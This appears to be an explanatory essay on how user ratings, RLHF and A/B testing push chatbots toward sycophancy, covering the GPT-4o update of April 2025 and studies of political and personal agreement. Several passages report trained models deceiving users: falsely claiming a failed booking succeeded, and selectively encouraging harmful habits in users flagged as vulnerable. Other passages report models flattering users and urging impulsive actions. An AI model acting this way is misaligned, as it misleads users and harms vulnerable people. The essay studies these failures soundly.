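Some feedback comes from users, who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, choose between two answers side by side, or come back the next day. Other feedback comes from people the developer pays to compare answers. Developers then usually use comparisons to build a reward model, a separate program that scores an answer by predicting how much people will like it.

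A common method assumes that if answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), a person will choose A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The reward model predicts that two answers with equal scores will each win half the time, and that an answer scoring one point higher will win 73 per cent of the time. The developer adjusts the model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. If raters pick the more flattering of two otherwise similar answers 56 per cent of the time, flattery adds about a quarter of a point to an answer's score.

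Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset of human choices that the AI company Anthropic had used in training. GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen. No feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points, but agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest. More truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

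Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings need a different training method from comparisons between answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that companies generally get a rating for a single answer, with no second answer to the same question to compare it with. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains a model directly on answers marked good or bad, without a reward model in between. Other methods also train without a reward model, but use preference pairs.

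### The training objective

In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. In its standard form, this preference fine-tuning tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

- π is the model in training, which gives every possible answer a probability.
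- E[r(x, y)] is the average score, where x is a prompt and y is an answer that the model writes to it.
- π₀ is the reference model, usually the chatbot as it was before this round of training.
- KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has moved from the reference. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the new model's answers, and it is zero if the two models are identical.
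- β sets how much that movement costs.

The second half of the formula is regularization, which developers need because a reward model is only roughly right. A chatbot trained against it for long enough can learn to give answers that score well for bad reasons.

The best solution multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a user asks whether to put her savings into her cousin's restaurant. The reference model praises the plan 20 per cent of the time and is candid about the risks 80 per cent of the time. Flattery scores about a quarter of a point higher, as in the example above. With β at 1, the share of flattering answers rises to 24 per cent. With β at 0.1, which makes the penalty weaker, it rises to 74 per cent, even though raters prefer flattery by only 56 to 44.

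The penalty limits the change in each round of training, but it doesn't limit the total change if the developer uses each updated model as the reference for the next round. With β at 1 and the same rewards every time, ten such rounds also take the share from 20 to 74 per cent. If every round used the original model as its reference, the share would stay at 24 per cent.

### What training on these rewards has done

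Real reward models score many qualities, so rewarding agreement doesn't always produce more of it. Sharma and colleagues tracked Anthropic's Claude 2 during reinforcement learning. As training went on, its comments on arguments depended more on whether the user liked the argument, and it more often repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the answers picked from larger sets repeated users' mistakes less often and agreed less often with their wrong beliefs. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier stages of training contribute to it too.

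*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) found a smaller effect. It compared an open model, Openchat-3.5, with Starling-LM, a version further trained with reinforcement learning. Starling-LM was sycophantic about poems, giving more positive comments 70 per cent of the time when the user liked the poem and 7 per cent of the time when the user disliked it. But reinforcement learning had added little to this sycophancy, and the paper presents the result as contradicting Sharma and colleagues. Starling-LM's reward model was trained on a dataset generated by a language model, so the result is weak evidence either way about human raters.

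Williams and colleagues ran repeated rounds of KTO on a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to claim that a failed booking had gone through, because simulated users who couldn't see the error gave better ratings when the chatbot didn't mention it. It also learned to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme.

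In another test, users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist, and only 2 per cent of them rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from background descriptions and encouraged harmful habits only in them. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Using other models to filter out problematic conversations before training helped in some settings but produced subtler manipulation in others.

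These results depend on the behavior of simulated users, whose weaknesses were written by the researchers. The background descriptions of the vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The experiment is good evidence of the effect of training on such feedback, but it does not show how many real users would give it.

### Choosing which version to release

User feedback can also affect a chatbot that isn't trained on it. Developers usually produce several candidates and compare how a small share of users react to the promising ones in an A/B test. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. If users react better to flattery, the test will favour a more flattering version. No regularization term applies at this stage,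 although staff can overrule the result.

xAI used something like this for its Grok chatbot. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the rewards for style and personality came from AI models that judged the answers. The company then gave preliminary versions to a growing share of users for two weeks without announcing it. In blind comparisons on live traffic, the new version beat the old one 64.78 per cent of the time. xAI doesn't say whether users or AI judges made these comparisons.

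### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user feedback pushing a chatbot toward flattery is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained of absurd flattery, and OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

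OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer post on 2 May explains that the update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

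The objective above shows how this could happen. When a developer uses several signals, r is a weighted sum of them. In the restaurant example, suppose the primary signal scores candid answers one point higher, thumbs score flattering answers one point higher, and β is 0.5. Training on the primary signal alone cuts the share of flattering answers from 20 to 3 per cent. If both signals have equal weight, they cancel out and the share stays at 20 per cent. If thumbs get 70 per cent of the weight, it rises to 36 per cent. A chatbot could therefore become much more flattering than its previous version even when the combined reward doesn't favour flattery, because the reward no longer favours candid answers. These weights are invented, and OpenAI's posts give neither its real weights nor the strength of any penalty.

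It is also unclear from the posts how new the thumbs signal was. The April post describes thumbs as part of how OpenAI normally teaches its models, while the May post says the update introduced an additional signal based on them. The software developer Simon Willison read the May post as describing the first such use, which surprised him because OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years. Both posts could be accurate if OpenAI had previously used thumbs in some other way.

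Before the launch, OpenAI's automated test results looked good and users in the A/B test liked the new version. None of the tests that could influence a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the winning candidate was called HH internally. Four employees said users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people, and three employees described a chat channel the team set up to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's post says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly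 flagged" in hands-on testing. Perhaps the company didn't count those discussions as testing, but the two accounts give different impressions of how much it knew.

Users in the A/B test favoured HH, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because of public complaints. The people who complained may have differed from those in the test, since people who post about a chatbot's manners are probably not typical users. Flattery may also please people in the first few conversations and annoy them later, which would fit OpenAI's comment about short-term feedback. The test compared whole versions, so it can't show how much of HH's advantage came from flattery.

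Restoring an earlier version didn't remove the problem either. That version, from late March, was among those that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

For its next major model, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used that score as a reward signal, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In tests on a fixed set of conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users. OpenAI designed the measure and ran the tests itself, and it calls the A/B results preliminary. Still, the drop suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy through training once they measure it.

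### Where a developer differs from a creator

Creators get likes on each post, and the studies of Instagram and Twitter found that people adjusted to them within days. ChatGPT's model changed less often and in larger steps, with five major updates in GPT-4o's first year. The time between updates lets a developer examine the feedback before it affects the model. But an update reaches everyone at once, so a mistake affects hundreds of millions of people rather than one YouTube channel's viewers.

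Regularization is only loosely like a journalist's professional norms. A norm against printing falsehoods rules out some changes but allows others. The penalty in the formula applies to any change in the model's answers, including improvements in honesty, so it would preserve a flattering model as much as a candid one. A closer equivalent to a professional norm is a separate reward, such as OpenAI's primary signal or its sycophancy score, that counts against an answer even if users love it.

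Developers also have more control over what they learn from their audience. The newsletter writer who turned off his report of popular links had to do so before he saw the numbers, because he couldn't have forgotten them. OpenAI could find a faulty signal, remove it and restore a saved model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would also retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, despite protests from some of the 0.1 per cent of users who still chose it daily.

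That control doesn't remove the commercial reason to please people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 colder, and that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

### Who supplies the ratings

Hired raters provide a form of pooled feedback, since they judge whatever answers the developer shows them and aren't choosing the product. Chatbot users are a retained audience, meaning people who have kept using the product. It therefore matters which group the feedback comes from, and companies have disclosed some information about this.

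| Signal | Who gives it | Disclosed use |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Users | A reward in the April 2025 update (OpenAI) |
| Side-by-side choices and usage | Users | Comparing versions in A/B tests (OpenAI) |
| Switching between models | Users | Training the router that picks which GPT-5 model answers (OpenAI) |
| Scores for style and personality | AI models | A reward for Grok 4.1 (xAI) |

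The European Union requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish summaries of their training data, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists user data among the sources that a summary must cover. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 confirms that the company trained on user interactions. Anthropic may train on a chat if the user presses a thumbs or feedback button or otherwise gives permission. The summary doesn't specify whether the rating itself becomes a reward. Anthropic could instead use a thumbs-down only to choose conversations for which someone then writes a better answer. Anthropic also pays people to compare answers, according to a passage from its Claude Opus 4.8 system card reproduced on the policy-tracking website ConductAtlas. Neither document gives the relative weight of feedback from paid raters and users.

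OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers that model and every later release of it, so it can't show whether a particular update gave more weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which was the crucial detail in April 2025. Other companies have disclosed less. The *xAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that studies large AI models, gives xAI no points for explaining how it acquires its data. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that tracks the European summaries, found none for 46 models.

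Even a full list of signals wouldn't show which users gave them. Suppose that 600 of a chatbot's 1,000 users prefer candid answers and 400 prefer flattering ones. If everyone sees the same number of answers, but the first group rates one in 100 and the second rates one in 20, 77 per cent of the ratings come from the second group. A developer who treated the ratings as a vote would wrongly conclude that most users prefer flattery, even though nobody has left the product or changed their mind.

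When users leave, the mix of people giving feedback also changes, as in the newspaper illustrations. Some users leave only partly. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which analyses users' comments about chatbots, describes people who noticed the flattery and stopped having conversations with the chatbot, using it only for practical tasks. They still count as active users, but they no longer rate the conversations in which flattery matters most.

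Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), a list of questions for AI companies, asks whether they have compared sycophantic and less sycophantic versions to measure the effect on user retention. Such a comparison would show whether flattery keeps users or drives them away, but not who left. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help if users tire of flattery, but only people who keep using ChatGPT for months can report long-term satisfaction. Neither of OpenAI's two posts about the update mentions asking people who had stopped using ChatGPT.

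## Whether people choose chatbots that agree with them

Users' reactions can make a chatbot more agreeable only if users favor agreement in their ratings or their choice of chatbot. Newspaper readers buy papers that share their political views, either because they enjoy agreement or because they take it as a sign of accuracy, and chatbot users could have the same motives.

Experiments on whether people prefer chatbots that agree with them seem to contradict each other. In one set, people gave higher ratings to a chatbot that took their side in a quarrel and said they were more likely to use it again. In another, people liked a chatbot slightly less when the researchers made it more agreeable. Results on politics conflict in a similar way. Most people offered a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot choose the one closer to their own views, but people who don't know which chatbot wrote an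 answer approve of balanced answers almost as much as answers that argue for their side.

### Advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. The first used posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The researchers chose four posts whose authors were blamed by the top comment but not by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each of 804 participants imagined being the author of one post and read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a version rewritten to blame the author. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a supportive or critical version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages.

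In both experiments, participants rated the supportive chatbot's replies 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13 per cent higher. Those who got support were surer that they had been in the right, and less willing to apologize or make amends, than those who got criticism. Participants called the supportive chatbot objective or fair about as often as the critical one, so they don't seem to have recognized the support as bias.

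The critical chatbot in the second experiment had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Someone who had behaved well would have had good reason to rate it low. The result therefore shows that people prefer support to automatic blame, but not that they prefer it to even-handed advice. This objection is weaker for the first experiment, where the critical reply followed the forum's judgment, but those participants were only imagining that the quarrel was theirs.

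The first experiment also varied whether the replies sounded like a close friend or a machine. The regression figures imply that taking the user's side raised the stated likelihood of returning by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale when the reply sounded like a machine, and by about 0.26 when it sounded friendly. A friendly tone raised the moral trust score of the critical reply by 0.41 and lowered that of the supportive reply by about 0.22. Perhaps people accept criticism more easily from a friendly voice and find friendly praise a little insincere. These differences only just reached statistical significance, but if they are real, a developer could get some of the benefit of agreement from a friendly tone alone.

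### Making a typical chatbot more agreeable

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested a change in the other direction. They had 1,510 Americans each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger, how to invest some money, or how much tax a hypothetical person owed. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then usually talked to a chatbot for two and a half to four minutes before deciding.

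The ordinary version of the chatbot had instructions to be friendly and concise. The other version had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Of the points the ordinary version raised, 62 per cent supported the user's leaning, compared with 77 per cent for the version with the extra instruction.

Participants found the more agreeable version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. After each conversation, about 65 per cent chose to keep the same chatbot for a later task rather than switch to a different one. This share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more agreeable version, a difference that could be due to chance. All these effects are small. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised usefulness by 0.18 points and repeat choice by about 5 percentage points, so model quality mattered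 about three times as much as the extra agreement.

The two sets of results are compatible because the researchers started from a similar level of agreement and changed it in opposite directions. Cheng and colleagues compared a supportive chatbot, which they checked affirmed users about as often as commercial models do, with one that affirmed them much less. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical chatbot with one that agreed more. If people like roughly the level of agreement that current chatbots provide, both changes would make them less satisfied.

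In an invented example, people are happiest when 65 per cent of a chatbot's points support them, and their dissatisfaction is the square of the distance from that figure. Their dissatisfaction is 9 with a typical chatbot at 62 per cent, 144 with a more agreeable one at 77 per cent, and 900 with a critical one at 35 per cent. People would strongly prefer the typical chatbot to the critical one and mildly prefer it to the more agreeable one, which is the pattern in the two papers. Training on their ratings would make a critical chatbot more agreeable, but only until it reached 65 per cent.

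Conlon and Schwardmann think developers may already have found this level. They sent 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each of the 30 tasks, to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more points for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as one-sided as the more agreeable chatbot in the experiment. Agreement rose slightly among models released since 2024, but the trend was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it continued, models would take about ten years to match the more agreeable chatbot.

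But a stable level of agreement doesn't prove that users prefer that level. Developers may be holding agreement down against their users' wishes, as OpenAI tried to do when it trained GPT-5 with a penalty for sycophancy. The measure could also miss some change because the researchers counted answers as evenly balanced when the AI judge found no points for either side. This happened in about a quarter of cases, and it makes models look more alike than they are.

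An average preference can also hide a group of users who want much more agreement. Suppose that one user in five is 10 percentage points more likely to choose the more agreeable version again, while the other four are 4.4 points less likely. The average would fall by 1.5 points, as it did in the experiment. If the users who prefer agreement rate more answers or stay longer, they will influence training more than the average suggests.

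### Personal validation and practical help

Whether people choose a chatbot that agrees with them probably also depends on the kind of question. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks had a correct answer and a cash bonus for finding it. Someone calculating a tax bill gains nothing from a chatbot that agrees with the wrong figure. Someone who has fallen out with her sister may want to hear that she herself behaved well, and the answer reflects on her as a person.

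Participants' requests for help fit this distinction. Before each task, Conlon and Schwardmann asked them whether they would rather use a chatbot conversation now or save it for a later task. Participants asked for the chatbot more often when a task had a correct answer or was complicated, and less often when it involved a moral choice or depended on what other people would do. Conlon and Schwardmann say that agreement may affect choices more strongly in areas closer to people's identity, such as politics and conflicts between people.

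The experiments also differed in whether participants could compare the two versions of the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants used both versions at least three times each, so they could notice that one rarely raised an objection. Cheng and colleagues' participants used only one version, which is closer to ordinary life, where someone who asks for advice about a quarrel rarely sees the answer a more critical chatbot would have given. People may dislike excessive agreement when they can see the alternative but accept it otherwise.

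### Political answers without a name attached

A political answer can contradict someone's opinion about taxes without criticizing their conduct, so people may react to it differently. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much approval an answer gains by taking the reader's side. They chose 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion and gun control, and collected 200 questions about them from Reddit, some neutral and some angry.

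Models from five companies answered every question in their usual way. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer arguing for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each. The researchers showed four answers to each of 7,434 people, who didn't know which model had written them. The table gives average approval separately for people who took the more conservative position on the issue and people who took the more liberal one. Approval runs from 0 for strongly disagreeing with "I approve of this AI response" to 1 for strongly agreeing.

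| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Argues the liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |

Compared with balanced answers, people approved of answers that argued their own side only about 0.06 more, but approved of answers that argued the other side about 0.21 less.

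Mullainathan and Shleifer's formula for newspaper readers predicts something similar, because discomfort grows with the square of the distance between the news and the reader's belief. If a balanced answer is one step from the reader's view and an opposing answer is two steps away, the discomfort is 1 for the balanced answer and 4 for the opposing one. The second step therefore adds three times as much discomfort as the first, and in these data it had about three and a half times the effect. The match may be partly luck, since nobody knows whether the two steps are equal.

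Even this small preference could give a company a reason to take sides if most of its users agreed with each other. When users are evenly split on an issue, approval averages about 0.69 for balanced answers and 0.61 for one-sided ones. If nine in ten users are on the liberal side, liberal answers average 0.72 and balanced ones still 0.69. One-sided answers match balanced ones when about 78 per cent of users are on the side they favour, whichever side it is. A company that wanted the highest approval would therefore give balanced answers to a mixed audience and start taking sides once enough of the minority had left.

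The preference also varies by issue. Conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower for balanced answers about abortion than for answers that argued their side, and liberals' approval was 14 per cent lower for balanced answers about moving police funding to social services. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin". On average, though, people rated an answer that argued only their side about as fair as a balanced one. Like the people who received supportive advice about their quarrels, they may not have seen one-sided agreement as bias.

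The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall found some demand for less slant. They showed Americans pairs of political answers on 30 issues without naming the models, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) reports that 10,007 people made 180,126 assessments of answers from 24 models. Participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. When the researchers prompted models to be neutral, the answers expressed more ambivalence, and users saw less slant in them and were on average more interested in using the model again.

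The abstract reports a modest rise in interest among Republicans. We can't tell from this whether they wanted neutrality or agreement, because an answer that leans less to the left is also closer to their views. Democrats are a better test, because a neutral answer is usually further from their views. In Stray and colleagues' data, replacing GPT's usual answers with its balanced ones raised approval on the conservative side from 0.60 to 0.68 and lowered it on the liberal side from 0.72 to 0.69. A company with equal numbers of users on each side would therefore get higher average approval from the change.

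### Choosing a chatbot with a known leaning

People who choose a chatbot usually know its name and something about its reputation. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), He, Horne and Nevo offered 293 Americans a choice of two chatbots for checking whether news headlines were true. Both used GPT 5.1. The researchers restricted one to left-leaning news sites and instructed it to reflect left-leaning principles. They restricted the other to right-leaning sites and instructed it to reflect right-leaning principles.

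Before choosing, participants saw a list of the news outlets each chatbot used. The left-leaning chatbot's list included the *Guardian*, MSNBC and *Mother Jones*, and the right-leaning one's included Breitbart, Fox News and Newsmax. Among liberals, 88.8 per cent chose the left-leaning chatbot, while 64.2 per cent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

Participants strongly favored the chatbot that matched their politics, but they were in effect choosing between two sets of news outlets, and they had no neutral option. They also chose before using either chatbot. Three-quarters of moderates picked the left-leaning one, so political agreement can't have been their only reason. They may have known its sources better or thought them more reliable.

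The chatbot's politics had much less effect on whether people believed it. In a separate experiment, 412 people used both chatbots. When a chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline, people's trust in the headline rose by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale. How far the chatbot seemed from their own politics made little difference, except when the headline was also far from their politics. When the chatbot correctly rejected a false headline, this distance made no detectable difference. So people who would pick a like-minded fact-checker can still learn from one with different politics.

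Commercial chatbots don't advertise their politics so openly, and people sort themselves less strongly among them. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and then chose which one to use. Some participants saw the systems' names and others saw neutral labels. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The reported partisan gap in choices was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in a later task that paid participants for accurate answers.

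If there were only two chatbots, and the parties were equal in size and mirrored each other's choices, a gap of 19.9 points would mean that about 60 per cent of each party chose their own side's chatbot and 40 per cent chose the other. Both companies would have a politically mixed audience, with about 60 per cent from one party, well below the 78 per cent at which one-sided answers became more popular than balanced ones in Stray and colleagues' data.

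People who are paid for accuracy have a reason to ignore political comfort, so a gap that persists suggests that many of them believed the congenial system was more accurate. This fits Gentzkow and Shapiro's account of newspaper readers better than the theory that readers simply enjoy agreement. But the payment may not be why the gap grew, because by the second task participants had also seen more of the systems' answers.

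*@Grok Is This True?* (Rand, Renault and Mosleh, 2026) analysed 1,671,841 fact-checking requests that users of X made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. On posts that both chatbots had checked, they gave the same rating 52.6 per cent of the time and opposite ratings 13.6 per cent of the time.

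Both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, though, so Republicans were not getting a fact-checker that always took their side. The requests are also public, so users may ask Grok partly to show which side they are on, and people asking a private question might choose differently.

### The name and the answers

A chatbot's reputation can affect people separately from what it writes. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Rand and his co-authors found that Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity.

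Stray and colleagues' table gives a similar impression of Grok. When the chatbots' names were hidden, people on the conservative side rated Grok's usual answers 0.60 and Claude's 0.64, so they did not favor Grok, which Republicans choose more often than Democrats do. The answers could still account for part of the partisan gap. People on the liberal side preferred Claude's by 0.09, compared with 0.04 on the conservative side, so Democrats would be more likely than Republicans to choose Claude even if nobody saw its name. But if only the answers mattered, Grok should be unpopular with both parties.

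The choice experiment that Törnberg and colleagues describe also suggests that both names and answers matter. Overall, 71 per cent of participants returned to a system they had previously preferred, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choices among four systems. Based on their persistence figures, the share was about 65 per cent when the systems had neutral labels and 77 per cent when they had names. So names made people somewhat more loyal, but most of the loyalty didn't depend on them. It could reflect habit, real differences in quality, or political agreement, and repeat choices alone can't show which.

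How far user feedback could change a chatbot's answers depends partly on whether people choose chatbots by their reputations or by their answers. If people go by reputation, a company could change its chatbot's answers for some time without changing who uses it, whereas each change would alter the audience if people go by the answers. The gaps of 10.3 and 19.9 points don't show which they do, because Törnberg and colleagues give one figure for each task and don't separate named systems from unnamed ones.

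Companies could also make political differences between chatbots more visible. Hall, speaking to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, mentioned the possibility of different models for different political views, which would lower the stakes because no company would seem to dictate values to everyone. He also asked whether an AI that told people only what they already believed would be good for them. If companies offered models for different political views, the choice between them would resemble the one between the two fact-checkers, where the gap was 53 points.

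### Ratings and continued use

People can also say that a chatbot was helpful, or that they would use it again, without giving anything up. Cheng and colleagues' participants predicted their own behavior, and nobody checked whether they returned. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the choice of chatbot had real consequences, but only for a randomly selected 1 per cent of participants and for a single short conversation. Stray and colleagues measured approval of one answer at a time. None of these experiments followed participants for months, so they can't show whether people would tire of a flattering chatbot or come to depend on it.

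OpenAI's test of its April 2025 update, by contrast, recorded what real users did. Their preference for the more flattering version seems to contradict Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people don't want more agreement than they already get. But the test couldn't isolate the effect of flattery, and the later complaints suggest that the update may have made the chatbot too agreeable for some users while pleasing others.

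High ratings don't mean that an agreeable chatbot is useful. Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* mentions research suggesting that people prefer personalized chatbots that share their political views, even though those chatbots leave them less informed. Users who don't know what a chatbot left out can't consider it when they rate the chatbot.

People also use chatbots for many things besides advice and politics. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a better model increased repeat choices by more than extra agreement reduced them. A user who finds a chatbot's political answers irritating may therefore keep using it because it is good with spreadsheets, just as viewers of the stations Sinclair bought may have kept watching for the weather and sport.

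## What happens when users' choices and chatbot training feed each other

Users who dislike a chatbot's politics may still use it for spreadsheets and give the company feedback, but if they leave, the next version learns from a different group of people. Computer scientists studied this loop before chatbots became popular, mostly with prediction programs that people stop using when the predictions are inaccurate for them.

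### One model and the users it loses

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, considered a single model that a developer retrains in rounds. In each round some users leave, more of them if the model served them badly, and newcomers arrive. The developer then adjusts the model to make the average error for everyone present as small as possible. For each group of users,

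next number of users = current number × ν(R) + b

Here R is the model's average error for that group, b is the number of newcomers, and ν(R) is the share of the group that stays, which falls as R rises.

Their simplest example has two groups of users, one at −1 and the other at 1. A user's error is the square of the distance to the model's position, and the share who stay each round is e^(−error). If the groups are equal, the model sits at 0, every user's error is 1, and 37 per cent of each group stays. With 100 newcomers per group in each round, both groups level off at about 158 users. If the right-hand group then gets five users ahead, the model moves slightly to the right, a few more of that group stay, and its lead grows by about 10 per cent a round, reaching 13 users after ten rounds and 36 after twenty. Eventually the model matches one group, and the other consists almost entirely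 of newcomers who leave after one round.

Hashimoto and colleagues prove that an even balance breaks down when small changes in the model affect departures strongly enough relative to the ordinary turnover of users. High turnover can therefore protect the balance. If the share who stay is e^(−2 × error), only 14 per cent remain each round, and the even stream of newcomers shrinks any lead by about a third. The outlet with 100 readers was exactly on the border between a stable and an unstable balance when its newcomers came equally from both camps, because the lead stayed at five.

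The researchers also tested the idea on text prediction, training autocomplete systems on tweets with different proportions of African-American English and standard American English. They had 1,000 online workers retype tweets in one of the dialects and say whether they would keep using the system. They then used these answers to simulate many rounds of use and retraining, because running real rounds would have cost too much. Ordinary training kept about 70 per cent of the users of African-American English. A method that gives extra weight to the examples with the largest errors kept 85 per cent, and only slightly reduced retention among the other users. In a public chatbot, this method would also give extra weight to people who deliberately submit bad data, because their examples produce large errors.

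In this work, users leave because the model makes mistakes. Applying it to political answers requires defining "error" as the distance between an answer and the user's opinion, and assuming that the developer is trying to reduce that distance. The model also has no competitors, so users who leave don't switch to another one.

### Several services and divided users

*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models users who can move between services. Each group gradually shifts its use toward the service with the smallest error for that group, while each service adjusts to reduce the average error for its current users. Neither side plans ahead. The analysis also assumes that there are at least as many groups as services, and that error rises in a bowl shape as a service's model moves away from what a group wants.

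Under these assumptions, the total error over all users never rises, and in almost every stable outcome each group uses only one service. When a group is split between two services, both adapt to it. Once one serves it slightly better, some of its members switch to that service, which then adapts to the group even more. A group can stay split only if both services serve it equally well and as well as possible, and a tiny change in what people want is enough to upset that balance.

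A stable outcome can still be bad for users. In a variant of an example from the paper, 45 per cent of users want a service at 0 on some scale, 45 per cent want one at 1, and 10 per cent want one at 5. The best arrangement of two services puts one at 0.5, for the two large groups, and the other at 5. The average squared distance between users and their service is then 0.23. But if one service starts out with only the group at 0, it settles there, and the other settles at 1.73, the average of the remaining users. The group at 1 is closer to 1.73 than to 0, so nobody switches. The average squared distance is 1.31, and the smallest group is 3.27 away from the nearest service.

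Adding services generally reduces total error. In a simulation with 50 groups, Dean and colleagues repeatedly split one service into two, and the total error fell, although some groups ended up worse off. A minority that a single model would have served poorly may find another that suits it. Judged by error alone, a market in which every political camp has its own congenial chatbot could be the best possible outcome, because this measure doesn't reflect whether the answers are true. Users could also divide by task, and Dean and colleagues suggest that one language model might attract creative work and another homework questions.

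*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) adds loyalty by giving each user a favorite service, which they use with some fixed probability regardless of quality. Otherwise, they pick the service with the smallest error. When that probability is at least one half, there are cases in which one service becomes arbitrarily bad for the population as a whole, even though a single model could serve everyone well. The service fits its loyal users perfectly and never gets data from anyone else. The proof shows only that such cases exist, not how often they would occur in real markets.

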